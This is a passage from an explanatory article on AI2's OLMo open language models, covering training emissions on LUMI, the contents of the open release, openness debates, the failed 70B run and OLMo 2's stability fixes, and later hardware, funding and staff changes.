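| CO2 at 0.610 kg per kWh (Australia) | 91 tonnes | 70 tonnes |

Hydropower causes some emissions, partly because reservoirs release greenhouse gases. AI2 mentions an estimate of 0.024 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which would give the Twin about 3.5 tonnes. On Australia's average electricity, the same run would have produced about 91 tonnes. AI2 also counted emissions differently for the two runs, using LUMI's own power supply for the Twin and a national average for the Australian run. If the Australian data centre bought renewable power, the method used for LUMI would give that run less than 70 tonnes.

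AI2 calls its estimates lower bounds. They exclude debugging, trial runs, downtime, and the manufacture, transport and disposal of the hardware. They also exclude water use, which matters for hydropower because water evaporates from reservoirs. The estimates don't include a credit for LUMI's waste heat, which according to *FinGPT* provides up to 20% of Kajaani's district heating.

Later AI2 studies suggest how large the missing parts can be. Morrison and colleagues multiply GPU power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and other computing equipment. If AI2's original figure covers only GPUs, and the same factor applies to LUMI, the Twin's total rises from 149 MWh to about 258 MWh. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) found that, for a later series of models, experiments before the final runs had about half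 as much environmental impact as the final runs. The share could have been higher for the first OLMo, because AI2 was still learning to train large models and was using a new machine.

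## What did the release give to open research, and what came after LUMI?

AI2's first release gave researchers nearly everything that went into a language model, so they could study how it learned and resume its training from partway through. The model was weaker than the best models available for download. AI2 had promised a much larger model for early 2024, but its training run failed. The team spent much of the year working out why, and used what it learned to build OLMo 2, which it trained on NVIDIA GPUs in the United States.

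### What AI2 published

The largest item in the release was Dolma, the training text. Groeneveld and colleagues count 4.4 billion documents and about 2.7 trillion tokens in it. Web pages make up 82% of the tokens, code from GitHub makes up 13%, and the rest is Reddit posts, scientific papers, old books and Wikipedia. AI2 trained on a sample of 2 trillion tokens. It published Dolma, the code that filtered and deduplicated it, and tools for analysing it.

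AI2 also released the final weights of OLMo-7B, the Twin and a 1-billion-parameter model, along with more than 500 checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates. A complete set for the Twin alone would take up about 12.6 terabytes, at 27.6 gigabytes per checkpoint. The release included the training logs, the training and evaluation code, and the materials for turning OLMo into a chat assistant. The Apache 2.0 license on the code and weights lets anyone use, change and sell them as long as they keep the required notices.

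Open training data makes some test results easier to trust. A model may predict a passage well just because it saw the same passage in training. AI2 therefore removed from OLMo's training data every document that shared a paragraph with Paloma, its test of how well models predict text from 585 domains. Outsiders can check this because the training data is public.

### Watching a model learn a fact

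Chang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used OLMo to study what happens when a new fact appears in a model's training data, an experiment that final weights alone would not allow. They added passages of invented facts, which the model could not already know, to the training batches at checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. They then continued training on Dolma and measured the probability the model assigned to the right answers after each update.

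The probability rose sharply whenever the model trained on one of the passages, then fell again as it trained on other text. The model learned a fact by training on it again before the previous gain had faded, which may explain why language models are bad at rare facts. The model forgot faster when the passage was repeated word for word than when it was paraphrased.

A researcher with only a finished model could fine-tune it on the same passages, but would have no earlier stages to compare. The result would show how the model reacts to new text after pretraining, not how it learned during pretraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), AI2's report on the next generation of OLMo, cites the experiment among several that used OLMo models, including work on memorization.

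### How open were the other models?

Other groups had published this much before AI2. Groeneveld and colleagues call Pythia and BLOOM the most open earlier models because both came with data, training code and checkpoints. They also say that LLM360, the project behind the Amber model, had goals similar to their own. Llama 2 was much less open. Meta released its weights and explained in depth how it had adapted the model for chat, but did not release the pretraining data.

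OLMo's advantage over the other open models was mostly that AI2 had trained it for longer. Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, an eighth as many as OLMo-7B.

OLMo-7B was still weak in some ways. It scored 28.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, where guessing would get 25%. Amber scored 24.7%, and Llama 2 13B, which is nearly twice OLMo's size, scored 55.7%. The first OLMo was therefore useful for studying how models learn, but not how they answer hard questions. AI2 soon raised the MMLU score to 52% in the next version by changing the data and the training method.

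### The arguments over openness

AI2 argues that scientists need full access to a model to study its biases and risks. A researcher with the weights can measure how often a model repeats a stereotype, but needs the training data to look for the text it learned this from, remove that text and train again. AI2 adds that others can build on its models instead of repeating the training, which saves money and energy.

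In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had used its open data from preference training, a later stage in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change a model's behavior, traced unwanted behavior to individual examples and tested ways to fix it. Ai2 also credits its open releases with helping independent researchers find gaps in models' medical knowledge. Ai2 picked these successes itself, but they are the kind of research it had hoped for.

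People can misuse an open model, and AI2 can't take it back once it's released. On ToxiGen, a test that tries to provoke hateful text about groups of people, the original OLMo-7B produced toxic text 81.4% of the time. Chat training reduced this to 1.7%, but anyone can still download the original.

AI2 accepts that openness carries this risk, but expects open models to speed up research on preventing harm. It also argues that a stricter license for OLMo would not have reduced the overall risk, because comparable models were already available under very permissive licenses. That argument is convincing for OLMo-7B, which could do little that other free models couldn't, but it would be less convincing for a model that was clearly better than everything else available. It also doesn't address the release of Dolma, which AI2 says likely contains toxic language, personal information and copyrighted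 text despite its filtering.

The AI2 team told Interconnects that it could make faster progress if it didn't have to release its data. Companies often offer to sell AI2 text, but they lose interest when it asks whether it can publish what it buys.

### What is missing

AI2 lost some checkpoints from successful runs, but the main gap in the release is the record of failures, which AI2 left out of its report for lack of space. This is a pity, because AI2 itself had learned a lot from the public OPT and BLOOM logs.

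Groeneveld told Interconnects that he would love to publish the failed runs, but there is always more urgent work. Somebody would have to convert and upload the checkpoints, open up the logs and explain what each run was meant to test, and usually only the people who ran it can do that.

In July 2024 the team released a new OLMo with weights and checkpoints but little documentation. Researchers found it hard to use, and the team later recommended the April version instead.

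### The large model that never came out

In 2023, AI2 announced a 70-billion-parameter model. The February 2024 version of its OLMo report listed a 65-billion-parameter model that was "still training". This model had 80 layers, compared with 32 in OLMo-7B, and its batches were to grow from about 2 million tokens to 16 million over the first 300 billion tokens. AI2 removed the model from the later version of the report.

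The team told Interconnects about a failed "70B" run in early 2024, almost certainly of the same model. The run stalled after 1.3 or 1.4 trillion tokens, having used about five times as much computation as OLMo-7B's whole run.

AI2 has not named the cluster. At the Twin's efficiency, getting that far on LUMI would have taken about 2.4 million MI250X hours, more than AMD's entire grant. Either the large model ran much more efficiently than the Twin, or most of the run took place elsewhere.

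The warning sign was the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the corrections to the weights. It rose slowly during training, and when it reached about 0.4 the run blew up. The team lowered the learning rate, increased the batch size and changed other settings. Each change got the run a little further, but it blew up again when the norm reached 0.4. Groeneveld remembers feeling terrible: "we were the training team that couldn't train at all".

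### Finding the cause with smaller models

Experiments at that size were too expensive, so AI2 looked for a fix at 7 billion parameters, where the spikes and the growing gradient norm also appeared. Amber did worse than OLMo on most tests, but its training was stable, so the team used it for comparison. This was possible because LLM360 had published Amber's data and full setup.

Waiting for spikes to appear naturally would have taken too long, so Walsh and colleagues made unstable setups fail quickly by shortening the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. To count spikes objectively, they used a "spike score", the percentage of measurements at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000.

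The biggest improvement came from a new way of setting the starting weights. The old one gave later layers smaller weights. For the parts of a layer that produce its output, the typical size was 1/√(2*dl*), where *d* is the model's width and *l* is the layer's number. In a model 4,096 wide, that is about 0.011 in the first layer and 0.002 in the 32nd. OLMo 2 uses 0.02 in every layer. In AI2's test, the change got rid of the loss spikes and cut the spike score of the gradient norm from 0.40 to 0.03.

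To see why, the team passed 50 documents through untrained models and compared the size of the internal signal at the first layer, *v*, with its size at the last, *v′*. They used the formula λ = (1/*n*) log(‖*v′*‖/‖*v*‖), where *n* is the number of layers. If λ is zero, the signal keeps its size. If λ is far from zero, the signal fades or explodes, and more so in a deeper model. OLMo 2's recipe brought λ closer to zero, both for the signals going forward and for the corrections coming back.

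Some spikes had a different source. They occurred in batches that often contained long stretches of repeated text, so AI2 removed documents that repeated the same short sequence 32 times or more. This prevented many spikes but had no effect on the growing gradient norm. Repeated text was not enough to cause a spike by itself, since the same sequence could cause one in a large model but not in a smaller one.

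AI2 made two further changes that only worked together. It moved the step that keeps signals in a steady range from the start of each block of the model to the end, and it added a similar step inside attention. The pair reduced the gradient's spike score from 0.108 to 0.069. AI2 also stopped shrinking the numbers that represent each token, because very small ones can produce very large corrections in the early layers.

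OLMo 2 came out in November 2024 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The larger model was trained on 5.6 trillion tokens, about four times as many as the failed run. This is good evidence for the new recipe, although it doesn't prove that the recipe would have worked for a model five times larger. Groeneveld suspects that some of the changes were unnecessary and wanted to test removing them. He is prouder of this investigation than of almost anything else he did at AI2.

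### AMD trains its own OLMo

AMD released AMD OLMo, a 1-billion-parameter model, in October 2024. It trained the model from scratch on 1.3 trillion tokens, using 16 nodes with MI250 GPUs. AMD used AI2's training code and a selection of text from a later version of Dolma.

The open release let AMD show customers a language model trained on its chips without writing a training program or collecting trillions of words. But AMD did not replicate AI2's own 1-billion-parameter model, which AI2 had trained on 2 trillion tokens from an earlier version of the data. AMD changed both the data and the length of training, so a difference between the two models could have several causes. AMD's model also can't help settle whether the Twin and OLMo-7B were equivalent, because it is a seventh of their size and AMD trained it on only one make of GPU.

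### Where AI2 went next

AI2 moved its main training runs to NVIDIA GPUs, using two clusters for OLMo 2. Jupiter has 1,024 H100s in Texas and is run by the company Cirrascale. Augusta has 1,280 H100s in a Google data center in Iowa. Each Jupiter node has four times the network capacity of a LUMI node.

| Model | Released | GPUs | Location or provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | February 2024 | AMD MI250X and NVIDIA A100 | LUMI and MosaicML |
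| OLMo 2 | November 2024 | NVIDIA H100 | Cirrascale and Google Cloud |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | NVIDIA H100 | probably Google Cloud |
| Olmo Hybrid | 2026 | NVIDIA B200 | Lambda |
| Olmicro | November 2026 | NVIDIA B300 | probably AI2's NSF and NVIDIA project |

The new clusters had early problems too. Walsh and colleagues mention badly seated cables and nodes listed in the wrong order, so AMD was not necessarily to blame for every problem on LUMI. AI2 had better tools by then. Its scheduling software ran a small multiplication on each GPU before a job started and took the node out of service if the test failed. Researchers could usually move a job between clusters by changing a single line.

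*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the next generation, describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. AI2 trained the smaller one on 5.93 trillion tokens. The report lists the same network technology that Augusta uses, so Google Cloud seems the likely provider.

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five small models with a total of 1,707 checkpoints. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters and takes about a week to train on 128 B300s. That run needs about as much computation as the Twin's, which probably took a month on 512 MI250Xs. The smallest takes about a day on a single node, so a university group could retrain it from scratch with changes.

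AI2 is also preparing for much larger models. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) tested AI2's software on models with up to 1.2 trillion parameters, using as many as 512 B300 GPUs, and briefly on one with 2.38 trillion. These mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of their weights for each token. FSDP, the method AI2 used on LUMI, suits them badly because it repeatedly collects and discards weights that most tokens never use. Tao and colleagues replaced it with a system that keeps the weights in place and sends the tokens to them.

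### Who pays for it now?

AI2's funding and staffing have been less stable than its release schedule suggests. Walsh and colleagues thank Google and Cirrascale for their support with OLMo 2's clusters but don't give the terms. AI2 has since won backing from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NVIDIA for a five-year, $152 million project. According to LabIndex, a directory of AI laboratories, the project's computing cluster opened in May 2026 and uses Blackwell Ultra hardware, the NVIDIA generation that includes the B300.

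In March 2026, GeekWire reported that AI2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Microsoft then hired him and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who led both OLMo and the $152 million project, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers, bolstering its Superintelligence team* that at least ten former AI2 people had gone to Microsoft by May, including the core of the OLMo team. Tao and colleagues list Groeneveld among the authors who did their work while at AI2, which indicates that he has left too.

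Particle News reported that the Fund for Science and Technology, which funds AI2, was also switching to a proposal-based system that favors applied projects. AI2's interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said that work on OLMo would continue, and so far it has.

### What came next on LUMI

The Finnish company Silo AI and researchers at the University of Turku later used LUMI to train larger open models than the Twin. They trained Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model for Finnish, English and code, on 1 trillion tokens, which took about twice as much computation as training OLMo-7B. They followed it with Viking, a family of models with up to 33 billion parameters that covers the Nordic languages. In 2024, AMD bought Silo AI, which had learned to train language models on AMD's chips.

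OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open models for the EU's languages, had 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI in 2025, three-quarters of the amount AI2 remembers AMD offering. LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, is also planned for Kajaani. EuroHPC selected LUMI-AI in December 2024 as part of a program of "AI factories", public computing centers for researchers and companies working on AI.

### Depending on other people's computers

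A fully open model still needs someone to provide the GPUs, and the provider has a lot of influence over what gets built. AMD took up AI2's proposal only after ChatGPT had made language models exciting. NVIDIA helps fund AI2's current project and sells the GPUs that AI2 now uses. Neither fact makes the models less open, but AI2 would find it harder to pursue a project that no chip company or funder wanted.

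Public computing suits a project on Finnish or Icelandic that a company might not find worth paying for, but it suits an American institute less well because of rules like LUMI's on where the lead investigator must be based. A grant of computing hours also doesn't pay for the engineers who have to maintain a model after its release.

AI2's best protection is being able to move between hardware and data centers. It has already switched from AMD to NVIDIA and used several data centers, and its published models remain available no matter who supplies the next cluster. Groeneveld hopes that outsiders will do more of the research. He imagines a university with 200 H100s testing an idea on models of up to 3 billion parameters, after which AI2 would try it at 30 billion. AI2 would still need someone to give it computing time for the larger run.
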